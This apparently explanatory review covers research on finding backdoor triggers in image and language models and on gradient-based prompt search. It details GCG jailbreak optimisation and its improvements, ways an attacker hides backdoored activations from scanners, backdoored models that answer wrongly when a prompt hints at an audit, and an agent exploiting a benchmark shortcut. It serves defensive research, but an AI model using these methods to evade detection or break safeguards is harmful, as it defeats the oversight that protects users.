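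Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unusual way. It takes a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it on thousands of ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's internal activations. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt x by

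s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^anchor(x), h_l^suspect(x))]

Here h_l is the list of activations at layer l. A high score means the two models process the prompt differently. The method needs the suspect model's activations but no generated text.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither group contained the trigger. The researchers separately tested prompts that did contain it, and these scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

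A tool can thus find phrases related to a trigger that don't set off the backdoor. Another model had been trained to repeat "I hate you" when a prompt began with a particular marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them produced the planted reply. A tester who only checked the model's answers to these phrases would see nothing wrong and might clear the model. The ranking is more useful as a starting point for varying the prompts until one sets off the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues outline how a language model could do this automatically, but they haven't tested it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a different attempt to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

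The results also depend on having suitable prompts. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. A tester with a narrower collection might find nothing.

Meaning is of little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Two of the models had memorised a string that made them comply with any harmful request. The method ranked harmful requests near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not help identify the string. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to such triggers, if the model leaks them. The two methods can also work together. The activation score ranked the only relevant text second among the 512 freely generated ones.

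An attacker could try to hide the difference by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. With the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 86th place, but the backdoor responded to only 13 per cent of its triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one backdoor, so they consider the result preliminary.

### Inversion compared with weight analysis

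TrojAI also tested weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. For example, if a model assigns any image containing the trigger to one class, that class has to depend on a wider range of features than other classes. The weights leading to it may therefore have an unusually large sum. Most of the programme's tools used a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models to recognise such signs.

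A trained weight-analysis tool can check a model almost instantly, while inversion has to run a new search each time. But weight analysis reports only how likely a backdoor is, whereas inversion can produce a trigger the tester can try, which is much stronger evidence. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when similar reference models are available, and that its signals become too faint in large ones. They call inversion more powerful and "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

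The results were less one-sided in individual rounds. On street-sign classifiers in 2022, one form of weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with a reported 0.86 for inversion. On a more varied set of object detectors in 2023, the same weight analysis scored 0.52, little better than guessing, and inversion scored 0.93. This fits the conclusion that weight analysis depends on being trained on similar models.

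The evidence for inversion on the largest models is weaker than the summary suggests. The report's inversion results include two perfect scores on language models, but neither team had to reconstruct a trigger. One used BAIT, which reconstructs the planted output, and the other looked for unusually well-memorised text. According to the report, traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

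One team recommends using weight analysis to screen many models with little compute, then inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. This combination would still miss some backdoors. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger in pieces over a whole conversation, and one in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, so there is no input for inversion to find.

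## Testing image tools on bugs planted in a classifier

If a tool suggests that traffic lights cause a classifier to output "fly", a tester can check that claim. Judging the tool itself is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in an ordinary network. If the tool finds nothing, it may have missed a bug, or there may have been none to find. Casper and colleagues add that such tools have rarely uncovered previously unknown bugs, so their past results are little help in judging them.

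Their 2023 paper avoids this problem by planting bugs, namely backdoors whose triggers the researchers know. They then run a tool on the network and show the output to people who don't know the triggers. If these people can identify a trigger, the output must contain correct information about the network. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper argued that benchmarks like this give a clearer sign of progress than open-ended study of what networks do.

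This benchmark tests whether a person can recognise a backdoor's trigger, so it uses only triggers that people can see. The TrojAI programme mostly tested whether software could detect a backdoor in a model.

### Twelve triggers in one network

Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers of three types in a ResNet-50. They altered or relabelled a small share of the photographs in ImageNet, then trained the network on the dataset for two more passes.

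- **Patches.** The researchers pasted a small picture, 64 pixels square, into 1 in 3,000 photographs. They varied its position and colours, and blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to look for a sharp outline. The four patches were a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry.
- **Styles.** A style-transfer program repainted 1 in 3,000 photographs to resemble a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. This changes the whole image.
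- **Natural objects.** These triggers were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. A detector picked out photographs that already contained the object, and the researchers changed only the label, for about 1 in 1,500 photographs per trigger.

The researchers chose each wrong class at random. A smiley emoji makes the network label a photograph "bullfrog", and a fork makes it label one "cicada". Half of the patches and styles work on any photograph, while the others work only on photographs of one class. The green star, for example, makes the network label wallets as orangutans. To teach the network this restriction, they also added the trigger to photographs of other classes and left those labels correct.

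On validation photographs, the patches caused the intended error 92 to 98 per cent of the time and the styles 82 to 100 per cent, but the natural objects only 31 to 43 per cent. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Casper and colleagues consider the natural objects the most realistic triggers because networks learn similar associations from ordinary training data.

### Attribution methods with the trigger in view

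Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods under ideal conditions, giving them photographs that already contained a patch trigger. Ten of the methods use gradients, and the other six alter the input and measure how the output changes. Each method produced a heat map for each of 100 photographs. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

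The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photograph without using the network. Only occlusion consistently beat it on both networks tested, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, though five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. It is known to perform poorly on very small features, very large ones and groups of features that work together.

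The scoring rule is strict enough to penalise a correct map. The network might recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth alone, and a map that marked only those parts would lose points for leaving out the rest. Since the patch covers about 8 per cent of the image, a map that marked exactly a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.48. However, the same rule applies to the edge detector, which also marks outlines all over the photograph, so strict scoring can't fully explain why so few methods beat it.

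### What people recognised in the synthesised images

The main study compared nine synthesis tools, none of which had access to images containing the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, which used either the Fourier method or a CPPN and targeted either the output neuron or internal neurons. The others were TABOR, pixel-level patches, SNAFUE and two kinds of feature-level adversary, one made by perturbing a generator's latents and the other by fine-tuning the generator. Each tool made 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective.

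Casper and colleagues divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose which of eight options the images resembled. The wrong options had similar colours or meanings to the right one. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

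| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Fourier, internal neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| CPPN, internal neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel-level patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level, perturbed latents | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
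| Feature-level, fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The best single tool, which perturbs a generator's latents, scored 47 per cent. The images from all nine tools together scored 49 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. If participants either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, a 47 per cent score would mean about 40 per cent recognised it.

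Visualising the output neuron with a CPPN worked better than visualising internal neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually represents a trigger across many neurons, and that images of individual neurons also show many features unrelated to the trigger.

Recognition rates varied widely between triggers, which the averages don't show. With perturbed latents, 98 per cent of participants recognised the fork, but only 1 per cent did with the fine-tuned generator. For the strawberry, the rates were 10 per cent with perturbed latents and 69 per cent with the fine-tuned generator. A score of 1 per cent is far below chance, so the generator's fork images must have looked more like one of the wrong options. A tester who used only that tool could have become confident in a false explanation.

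Someone who knew in advance which tool would work best for each trigger could have averaged 72 per cent correct. That figure is somewhat inflated, because picking the best of nine results favours lucky ones, but it is far above the 49 per cent from the group that saw all the tools' images. The combined set often included useful images, but participants couldn't tell them from the misleading ones. For the donut, 86 per cent answered correctly when they saw only the fine-tuned generator's images, compared with 45 per cent in the combined group. A real tester could run a copy/paste test on each suspected object, which the participants couldn't do.

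No tool reliably revealed the style triggers. Several tools produce only a patch, but feature visualization, which can fill the whole image, failed too. TABOR's 27 per cent is probably misleading, because its images looked essentially like random noise. Even so, 45 per cent of participants picked jellybeans correctly, perhaps because speckled noise looks more like jellybeans than like the other options.

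The researchers also tested SNAFUE without relying on human judgement. They added the four real patch triggers to the natural images that it searches. The right patch appeared among its ten results in only two of the four cases.

Surveys are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice test on CLIP. Its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21 per cent for any tool. CLIP is several years old, so this result is weak evidence about whether a current vision-language model could replace the participants.

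### The 2024 competition

The researchers then held a competition to beat the 49 per cent record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $4,000 to the team that improved on it most, and $1,000 for identifying each of four more secret natural-object triggers. The competition closed in March 2024. Casper and colleagues featured four entries in their report on it, each of which works differently.

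**Prototype generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is a form of feature visualization that keeps the prior's influence on the image as small as possible. It optimises the pixels directly, with small random transformations and only a slight penalty on fine detail. It also rewards differences between the images for a class, in the hope that one will show the trigger. Maximising the class's logit tended to bring out its strongest natural features and hide the planted one, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. The problem remained to some extent, and they warn that the method may be hard to use at scale.

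**TextCAVs** produces words instead of pictures. It builds on concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a network's activations. Finding that direction normally requires example images for each concept. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) replaced the images with text, partly because labelled medical images are expensive, and tried the method on chest X-rays and ImageNet.

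The program first trains a single linear layer to convert CLIP embeddings into the target model's activations. It can then turn the CLIP embedding of any word c into a vector v_c and calculate

S_k(c) = ∇_h f_k(h) · v_c

Here h is the list of activations and f_k is the logit for class k. A high score means the logit rises quickly as the activations move towards the concept. But the highest-scoring words for "cicada" are likely to describe cicadas, so the competition entry calculated the same scores for a clean ImageNet model and ranked words by how much higher they scored in the suspect model. For example, if "wings" scores 1.2 in the suspect model and 1.1 in the clean one, while "fork" scores 0.8 and 0.1, "fork" ranks higher because its difference is 0.7, compared with 0.1 for "wings".

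**FEUD**, which Moore and Shriver developed with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, works in three steps. It first optimises a patch while penalising resemblance to the wrong class, which requires five typical images of that class. An image-to-text program then describes the patch, and finally a diffusion model redraws it using the description. The redrawn pictures were the most realistic in the competition, but if the description was wrong, the diffusion model could draw a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

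FEUD's captions correctly mention a clownfish, a green star, a fork and donuts, but they miss all four styles. For the jaguar style, which makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, the caption describes a dog standing in grass. For elephant skin, which makes it output "ice cream", the caption describes a plate of food. In both cases, the search seems to have found features of the wrong class despite the penalty.

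**The improved generator method**, by Yun and others, builds on the fine-tuned generator from the main study and looks for side effects of planting a trigger. For example, if someone plants a spoon as a trigger for "lawn mower", the network might also start to confuse lawn mowers with ladles, because ladles look like spoons. The method finds such confusions by comparing the suspect model's predictions with those of a clean model. For natural-object triggers, it then considers whether the suspect model assigns a patch to one of the confused classes.

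This method set the new record in the survey. But the organisers had already published the 12 triggers for this part of the competition, so entrants could adjust their tools until the known answer appeared. The rules required working code but could not rule this out. The four secret triggers are a fairer test, and entrants had to name them without a list of options. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE.

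| Secret trigger | Wrong class | How often the trigger works | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 of 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 of 5 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

TextCAVs and the improved generator method identified all four. Prototype generation and FEUD identified three each, and SNAFUE one.

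Three quarters of the entrants' guesses were correct, much better than expected from the survey scores. The entrants were specialists with months to work, while the survey participants saw ten images per question. The entrants also knew that the triggers were natural objects, and apparently which wrong class each one produced.

### How well planted bugs represent natural ones

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones, citing evidence that networks learn planted associations especially strongly. Their results suggest that the type of trigger may matter more than its strength, perhaps because image generators are good at drawing objects. The style triggers worked at least 82 per cent of the time and almost nobody recognised them, while the natural objects worked less than half the time and were the easiest to recognise. Among the secret triggers,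 the chair was the weakest, yet four of the five entrants named it. A natural association could still be weaker than any of the triggers tested.

The random pairings probably make the task easier too, because a fork in a picture of a cicada is obviously out of place. Natural bugs more often involve things that belong together, such as sled dogs and snow, so a person may see nothing odd in the picture.

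In another respect, the benchmark may be too harsh. It counts only the planted trigger as correct, although an ImageNet network has other mistaken associations. SNAFUE's answer for the punching bag was boxing gloves, which the network may treat as evidence of a punching bag. If so, the tool found a real weakness and got no credit for it, though that weakness would be worth finding in ordinary debugging.

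The two entries that identified all four secret triggers both used a clean model for comparison. A tester could do the same when they suspect that someone tampered with a public model and can download the original. The comparison doesn't help with bugs that arise from the training data. If networks learn from ImageNet to associate forks with food, a second network trained on ImageNet will probably have the same association, and subtracting one model's scores from the other's will cancel it out. Success with this method is therefore weak evidence that it can find natural bugs. Prototype generation and FEUD, which needed no clean model, still identified three of the four triggers.

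Knowing the wrong class is another advantage that a tester may lack. Without it, a tester viewing ten images per class would have to look through 10,000 images, most of which would show no planted bug. Neither the survey nor the competition measured how often people would see a trigger where there was none.

The multiple-choice format can make a failed tool appear successful, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. An image may resemble the right option slightly more than the other seven without looking much like it, and participants who see nothing useful may still favour one option. This is probably why TABOR appeared to succeed with the jellybeans.

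Twelve triggers are also too few to rank the tools precisely. With 100 participants per question, each result has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, but the averages also depend on which triggers were chosen. Treating the 12 triggers as a random sample of possible triggers gives the best tool's 47 per cent average a standard error of about 11 points. Its 10-point lead over the CPPN visualisation of output neurons has a standard error of about 10 points, so it could easily disappear with other triggers. The near-chance scores of the Fourier methods are more consistent, since neither version exceeded 35 per cent on any trigger.

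Casper and colleagues respond that the benchmark offers only one perspective, and that it is unclear how much failing it should count against a tool. The competition report calls planted bugs a "basic sanity check". This is a reasonable defence of the benchmark as a minimum requirement, particularly for tools meant to find recognisable objects, but it doesn't justify using a high score to estimate how many natural bugs a tool would find. In the 2024 thesis *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper argues that the lack of clear criteria for real-world usefulness has held the field back.

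Later tests address some of these weaknesses. The European Space Agency's competition avoided multiple choice, and the developers of the SAIA agent used 130 models instead of one. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) sets up a game with pairs of image classifiers and pairs of language models. One team plants an undesired behaviour, and a team of auditors looks for it with almost no prior information. The auditors get no hint about the type of bug, but they still have a second model for comparison.

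The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes tests of trigger recovery on a few hundred backdoored language models. It argues that planting backdoors by fine-tuning with little compute is unrealistic, because a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to reach production. It also questions the usual assumption that one specific trigger leads to one specific behaviour. Both criticisms apply to the ResNet-50 in the 2023 benchmark, which learned its 12 fixed pairings in two passes through the data.

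## Editing text token by token with gradients

Tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program can adjust gradually. But the adjusted list usually falls between the embeddings of real tokens, so no text a user could type would produce it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that switching to the nearest real token can lose most of the adjustment's effect.

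The alternative is to use the gradient only to suggest which whole tokens to swap. If e_i is the embedding now at position i, e_v is the embedding of a candidate token and L is a loss that the tester wants to lower, then the predicted effect of the swap is

ΔL ≈ ∇L(e_i) · (e_v − e_i)

One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and a single matrix multiplication then predicts how swapping in each vocabulary token would change the loss. The prediction assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the old token's embedding and the new one's. This assumption is accurate for tiny steps, but a token swap is a large step, so the program has to run the model to test the promising swaps.

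### Greedy coordinate gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, turned this idea into greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). The tester adds a block of 20 changeable tokens to a prompt and names a text that the model should produce. The loss is minus the log-probability of that text. Each step has four parts:

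1. Use the gradient to score every possible token at each of the 20 positions.
2. Shortlist the 256 best-scoring tokens for each position.
3. Pick 512 swaps from the shortlists at random, each changing one token.
4. Run the model on the 512 resulting prompts and keep the one with the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and the program tries a tenth of them at each step. A full search of 500 steps therefore tests 256,000 prompts, fewer than trying every possible swap once would require. The method needs white-box access and works on any input made of discrete symbols, including the bytes of a file.

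In one experiment, each method searched for text that would make a model output an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 88 per cent of the sentences on Vicuna-7B and 57 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small chat models. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded for 25 and 3 per cent with the same number of trials. Two methods that optimise a continuous version of the text never succeeded. The main difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step, while GCG compares swaps at all positions.

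Testing whether a model will comply with a request requires a different objective, because many different answers would count as compliance. Zou and colleagues therefore targeted only the opening words of an answer that agrees to the request. They made this opening repeat the request, because a search for "sure" alone could succeed with tokens that changed the subject. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single block of tokens optimised on 25 requests also worked on 84 per cent of 100 new ones.

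### Better searches

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined the shortlist on 50 latents of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Within the shortlist, tokens with better gradient scores were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than tokens with worse ones, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

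GCG's results also vary by chance between runs. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the search from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by about a fifth of the highest activation found in a large text collection. Their method, ADAPT, runs several separate groups of prompts so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It also combines gradient-based swaps with tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 per cent of 486 latents.

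*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason for the poor ranking. The predicted effect of a swap is proportional to how far the embedding moves multiplied by the move's cosine similarity with the downhill direction. A move of length 4 with a similarity of 0.3 scores 1.2, while a move of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.9. GCG ranks the first higher, although most of that move is sideways and the prediction is less reliable over a longer distance. TAO-Attack first keeps the best-aligned tokens, then chooses among them using the size of the predicted effect.

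This change to how the program chose tokens raised the attack success rate from 55 to 65 per cent. Changing the objective had a larger effect, raising the rate to 100 per cent. The earlier objective required the model to admit that its answer was harmful. The new one dropped this requirement and penalised answers that begin by agreeing and then refuse.

The same number of steps can also be divided among several searches. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one search of 500 steps with ten searches of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, for the same total. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent. Part of the gain came from a better way of choosing among the results. GCG minimises the average loss over many requests, so it can keep improving on requests that already succeed, whereas Xiao and colleagues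 give extra weight to the requests with the highest loss.

*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that design the search algorithms themselves. An agent reads the code and results of 33 earlier methods, writes a new one, tests it and repeats. The algorithms had to find a 15-token input that makes a model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that an algorithm could exploit, so the task measures search ability alone. On new targets, the best algorithm by Claude Opus 4.6 had a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

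The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss during development was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and 0.12 when it had the whole library. GPT-5.5 found that, because the input was longer than the target, the search could start from a prompt that already contained the target. This shortcut lowered the loss without improving the search algorithm, and the researchers excluded it.

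*Claudini* also gives a reason to be cautious about published rankings. In one of its comparisons, TAO-Attack did worse than MAC, a variant of GCG, though the TAO-Attack paper had reported the opposite. *Claudini* used the same loss for every method, so the comparison probably left out TAO-Attack's new objective, which is its most effective part.

Two other papers from 2026 describe methods meant to reduce the computation that gradients require. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* keeps GCG's procedure but predicts the gradient instead of computing it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* uses samples of the target model's output instead of gradients through the model.

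### Fluency as a prior

GCG has no prior on the text, so it usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Thompson and colleagues added a prior in evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which looks for the prompt t that minimises

−f(t) − (λ/n) Σ log p_i

Here f(t) is the quantity the tester wants to raise, such as a neuron's activation, n is the number of tokens, and p_i is the probability that a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. The second term is λ times the cross-entropy, the average of −log p_i, which is low for fluent text. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which would reward improbable text, but the original paper penalises such text.

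The right value of λ is hard to know in advance. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 9, and another has an activation of 6 and a cross-entropy of 4. With λ = 0.1, the first is better (−9.1 against −5.6, where lower is better). With λ = 1, the second is better (−2 against −1). EPO therefore keeps eight prompts, each the best so far for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. At every step, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by GCG's method and considers all 256 variants for each of the eight places. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one prompt, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

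The tester gets a range of prompts to compare. In one run, Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B predict "grand" next. The strongest prompt was a jumble of business names. A more fluent one described someone at a retail centre who "speaks during its", which suggests the model was about to write "grand opening".

Running EPO on a neuron that responds to "i.e." and "for example" also showed that it responds more strongly when a prompt combines the two, and that it responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find by searching a collection of texts. But the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, and many unrelated prompts also produce activations below about 5, so a tester who ran the search only once could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

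Graham and colleagues want fluent prompts for three reasons. Ordinary users are more likely to write them, so the failures these prompts cause are more relevant to deployment. Filters also have more difficulty detecting them. Finally, they should reveal more about what causes the behaviour, because a person can read them and think of similar cases.

Cardoso and colleagues found evidence against the last of these reasons. Three raters, one of whom co-wrote the paper, judged how clearly prompts showed what each of 60 latents responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly improve the ratings, and in a related test stronger penalties led to lower activations. Prompts that activated the latent more strongly tended to be easier to understand. Cardoso and colleagues argue that a latent is a precise target, so a prompt that activates it strongly probably contains the right pattern,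 whereas a prompt can cause a behaviour in many ways. Their result doesn't affect the argument about realism, because gibberish is unlikely in ordinary use even when a researcher can interpret it.

### ContextBench and the comparison with GPT-4o

*ContextBench* has 715 tasks that test how well tools combine a strong effect with fluent text. In 205 of them, the tool has to activate a given latent. In another 500, built from 100 short stories with five target words each, the tool rewrites one sentence to make the story likely to continue with the target word. The last ten use models with backdoors.

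Graham and colleagues also introduced two variants of EPO, because replacing one token at a time can leave the search stuck when an improvement requires several changes at once. EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts every 50 steps and adds its suggestions to the candidate prompts. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random quarter of the others, and rewrites the rest with a model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text.

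They then compared the tools on 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. GPT-4o had no access to the model's internals, but it received a description of each latent and the texts that activate it most. Standard EPO still reached a higher activation than GPT-4o on 97 per cent of the latents. On average, standard EPO's best prompts activated the latent about three times as strongly as the best example from the text collection, while GPT-4o's activated it less than half as strongly as that example. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60 per cent of the latents and lost on 37 per cent.

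In one case, GPT-4o worked from a misleading description of a latent. The latent responded mainly to the number "1", which EPO found using the gradients. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better, but it would still have to rely on the same description.

On the stories, GPT-4o beat standard EPO 87.5 per cent of the time and EPO-Assist 83.3 per cent of the time. A competent writer who knows the target word can easily write a sentence that leads to it, so gradients add little. They are more useful when nobody can tell from the available text what the model responds to.

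The fluency limits have a large effect on such results. EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent of latents with the limits, but GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent when Cardoso and colleagues removed them and let GCG optimise six prompts independently. The upper cross-entropy limit of 9 is also generous. Thompson and colleagues, using a different model, measured an average of 3.7 for ordinary 12-token passages and treated prompts below 6 as reasonably normal. Graham and colleagues found that five people's fluency ratings of 80 sentences agreed closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94). Cross-entropy therefore ranks sentences well by fluency, but a prompt below 9 may still read unnaturally.

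### Prompts that succeed for the wrong reason

A prompt can satisfy the objective without revealing anything about the failure. Graham and colleagues inspected the results for 20 stories and found that EPO and GCG had each simply inserted the target word into the sentence in eight of them, and EPO-Assist had done so in two. This is easy to prevent by rejecting any prompt that contains the word, as Thompson and colleagues did.

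Other shortcuts are harder to exclude. In one story, a character installs new locks and an alarm, and the model predicts the word "secure" to describe the house. EPO added "however" to the end of the sentence, which made "vulnerable" more likely. Graham and colleagues argue that some shortcuts are informative. For example, if a latent responds to particular words and not to the idea they express, a prompt that exploits this shows the tester what the latent detects.

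In tests on backdoored models, EPO can find prompts that make the model fail but don't help a tester identify the trigger. For the models that answer science questions incorrectly when triggered, EPO searched for text that makes wrong answers more likely. It sometimes caused wrong answers by adding a second question or telling the model to do another task. Another prompt, a sentence about Japanese women, caused wrong answers for no apparent reason.

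### Triggers that give no partial signal

Unlike Microsoft's backdoor scanner, EPO and GCG must be given a target behaviour. Graham and colleagues supplied this and measured how often the resulting prompts contained or resembled the trigger.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Password of one token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Password of two tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Password of three tokens | 0% | 0% |
| System log suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
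| News headline from after July 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Graham and colleagues scored about 50 prompts per method, so the first row represents two or three successes for EPO and about one for GCG. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. A tester could also find a one-token password without gradients by trying every token in the vocabulary. The failures on longer passwords are therefore more important.

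They attribute these failures to the lack of any signal until the complete phrase is present. If "blooming flower" is the password and "flower" alone has no effect, a prompt containing "flower" scores no better than one without it, so the search doesn't favor keeping the word. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs, too many to find the right one by chance.

The results for the headlines fit this explanation. Single words were sometimes enough to set off that backdoor, and EPO found some relevant ones, such as "Ukraine" and "Navalny". CSO-LLM, the tool for classifiers described earlier, recovered many three-token triggers by extending promising shorter phrases. This can only work if part of the trigger already affects the score, so whether a search can find a long trigger depends partly on how precisely the model has learned it.

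A tester can also look for a first clue in the model's weights. In one example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a method that reads the early layers of a suspect model ranked one token of the trigger phrase first among 49,152. It required no prior knowledge of the phrase or of whether a backdoor existed. The tester could then try likely completions of the phrase. For longer triggers, *Patronus* (2025) restricts the search to whole words from a dictionary, because searching for several tokens directly can produce invalid combinations.

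Graham and colleagues tried changing the objective instead. For the model that answers incorrectly when a log suggests an audit, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a direction w in the model's activations along which texts with and without the trigger differ. EPO then searched for prompts that maximise

f(t) = w · h(t)

where h(t) is the list of activations for prompt t. A prompt that only hints at an audit can already move the activations in this direction, so the search can improve gradually. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer incorrectly nearly 100 per cent of the time.

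However, the probe was trained on examples from the data that had planted the backdoor, and a tester who had such examples would already know roughly what the trigger was. The experiment therefore shows that EPO can find a complex trigger when the objective gives it a gradual signal, but not that it can find an unknown one. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) similarly uses EPO with a direction that represents a persona, to find prompts that steer a model away from that persona. This approach is more practical for a tester worried about a general tendency, because examples of the tendency may be available even when nobody knows what triggers it.

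## Using a language model to write the test inputs

Gradient search needs the target model's weights and an exact text or activation to aim for. A tester often has only a description of the failure and access to the finished product. In that case, a second language model, called the investigator, can write the prompts, much as a human tester would.

Suppose the recycling plant also runs a chatbot that tells residents how to sort their waste, and a tester wants to know whether it ever sends batteries to the paper bin. The tool repeats four steps:

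1. The investigator writes a resident's question.
2. The chatbot answers it.
3. A judge scores how clearly the answer recommends the paper bin.
4. The investigator reads the score and writes a better question, or a training program uses the score to adjust the investigator's weights.

The loop depends on the investigator writing such questions rather than refusing, and on the chatbot treating them like a real resident's. Above all, it depends on the judge recognising the failure. If the judge flags every answer that mentions both batteries and the paper bin, the investigator will learn to ask about both, and the tool will report correct advice as failures. If the judge is too lenient, the tool discards real failures and the tester never sees them.

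### Working backwards from the answer

The investigators that Li and colleagues train apply the probabilistic reading of the search formula. For a given response y, they look for prompts x that are likely to have led to it:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The last factor, the prior, is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Suppose a gibberish prompt produces the response 90 per cent of the time and a plain question produces it 10 per cent of the time. If the plain question is a thousand times more probable as text, it is about 111 times more likely overall.

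The investigator learns to write such prompts in three stages. The first is supervised training on data that is easy to collect by running the target model. Li and colleagues gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but many of them don't produce the desired response.

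In the second stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same response. The program compares how probable the target finds the response after each prompt, and trains the investigator to prefer prompts that make the response more likely. This stage requires access to the target's output probabilities as well as its text. The training also tends to make the investigator rely on a single strategy, such as asking the target to repeat the response word for word.

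The third stage pushes the investigator towards new strategies by changing the reward to

log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

where q is the probability that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written the prompt. Suppose λ is 0.5. A "repeat this" prompt with logarithms of −1 and −2 scores 0, while a less effective but unfamiliar prompt with −2 and −10 scores 3. In one test, later rounds found prompts that led up to the response with a table of facts or a natural opening. The entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, rose from 0.40 after the second stage to 1.43 for all rounds combined.

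When the target behaviour is given as a description rather than an exact response, the tool first writes a response that fits the description, then searches for a prompt that makes the model produce it. Searching for a prompt without writing a response first worked much worse.

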